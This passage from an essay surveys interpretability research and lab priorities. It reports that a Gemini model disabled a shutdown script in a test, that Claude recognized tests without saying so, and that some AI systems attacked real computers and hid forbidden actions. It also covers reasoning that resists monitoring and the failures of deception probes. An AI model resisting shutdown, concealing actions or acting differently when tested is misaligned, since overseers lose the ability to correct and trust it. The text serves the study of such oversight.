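Reading a model's written reasoning is an obvious choice because it draws on different evidence from a probe, but it is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

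*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, developed by Anthropic researchers, for putting activations into words. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation in writing and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found descriptions suggesting that the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, they confirmed these findings with other methods.

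Changing a model's situation can be a better way to check why it acted as it did than examining the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of math problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A probe for shutdown resistance might have correctly flagged this behavior, but a developer who took the flag as proof that the model wanted to survive would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

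### Why the laboratories changed course

The shutdown experiment comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues published on 1 December 2025 to explain why they had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to get a readable description of any activation. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations from a few features. The autoencoders improved on this measure, but nobody could say what a given amount of error meant in practice.

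Nanda and his colleagues learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that probes built on a few readable features would work better on new kinds of data, but mostly they did not. Results on removing harmful knowledge from models were also poor. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it has information about a person. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks a purpose-built dataset works better. They now choose a safety problem, find a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest methods first.

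Some readers objected that important science rarely starts from a plan for being useful. One asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change. The team concedes that the objection might be right and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended work. But it expects researchers to do too much of this work because they enjoy it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that if researchers fully understood a small model, they might find patterns that recur in larger models and learn how to make those models understandable too. A method that can't handle today's largest models could therefore still be worth pursuing. This is a reasonable bet if there is enough time, but it offers little help to a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model.

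Anthropic's team, long the best-known advocate of full decomposition, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. His reasons include the decline in readable reasoning and incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These reasons are mainly about urgency, so one can accept them and still believe that full decomposition would eventually succeed.

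In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a short explanation could capture what a language model does. A model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, a far smaller model should be able to do the same work. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect many of the dangers. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. They therefore want researchers to start from representations spread over many neurons, and to measure and steer those directly.

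Their argument about size is convincing for a whole model but not for a single behaviour. One species of bacterium explains general paresis, although nobody could describe the patient's brain in a paragraph. The experiments with refusal directions and the assistant axis support their advice to work with patterns across many neurons, since steering along these directions changed behaviour even though researchers had no complete account of the network. But a higher-level marker can be as unreliable in new cases as a lower-level one. They criticize work on single neurons because a neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different dataset, and deception probes have failed in much the same way. In depression, patterns across the whole brain were little better than single measures at identifying patients.

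Goodfire argues for studying individual neurons partly because it has evidence that most of them are readable. Cammarata adds in his essay that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, whereas the model itself uses the neurons. Studying them directly might also explain why a marker reacts to something unexpected. One neuron he describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated roles.

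### Can accounts at several levels be true at once?

An account in terms of neurons and an account in terms of intentions need not compete, because both may correctly describe the same network. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test this. A researcher writes a simple account with a few variables and specifies a map that links each variable to some of the network's activations. She then changes a variable in the account and makes the corresponding change in the network. The account passes if

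prediction of the account after the change = output of the network after the corresponding change

for every such change. In practice, she usually copies the activations for one variable from another run and counts how often the network's output matches the prediction.

Suppose that, according to the account, a model's answer about a bridge depends on whether it represents the bridge as safe and whether it is trying to mislead. In one run the model is honest and represents the bridge as unsafe, so it answers "unsafe". In another it is trying to mislead and represents the bridge as safe, so it also answers "unsafe". If the researcher copies only the activations for trying to mislead from the second run into the first, the account predicts the answer "safe", which the model gave in neither run. If she had only found activations that encode the coming answer, copying them would leave the answer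 at "unsafe". The test can therefore expose a confusion between trying to mislead and the coming answer, which may have made the deception probes read lies backwards.

Passing a causal abstraction test is weak evidence if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. The map itself can calculate the variables from whatever information the activations contain, then produce new activations that happen to give the right output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without limits on the map. With non-linear maps, the predictions matched the outputs more than 80% of the time, even in networks with random weights.

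Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but a correct account would then fail if the network encoded a variable non-linearly. The paper offers no way to know in advance how complex a map should be, but it does find that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as a network trains. A researcher testing an account of deception could therefore try increasingly complex maps on both the trained network and an untrained copy. If a simple map works only on the trained network, the account probably describes something the network has learned.
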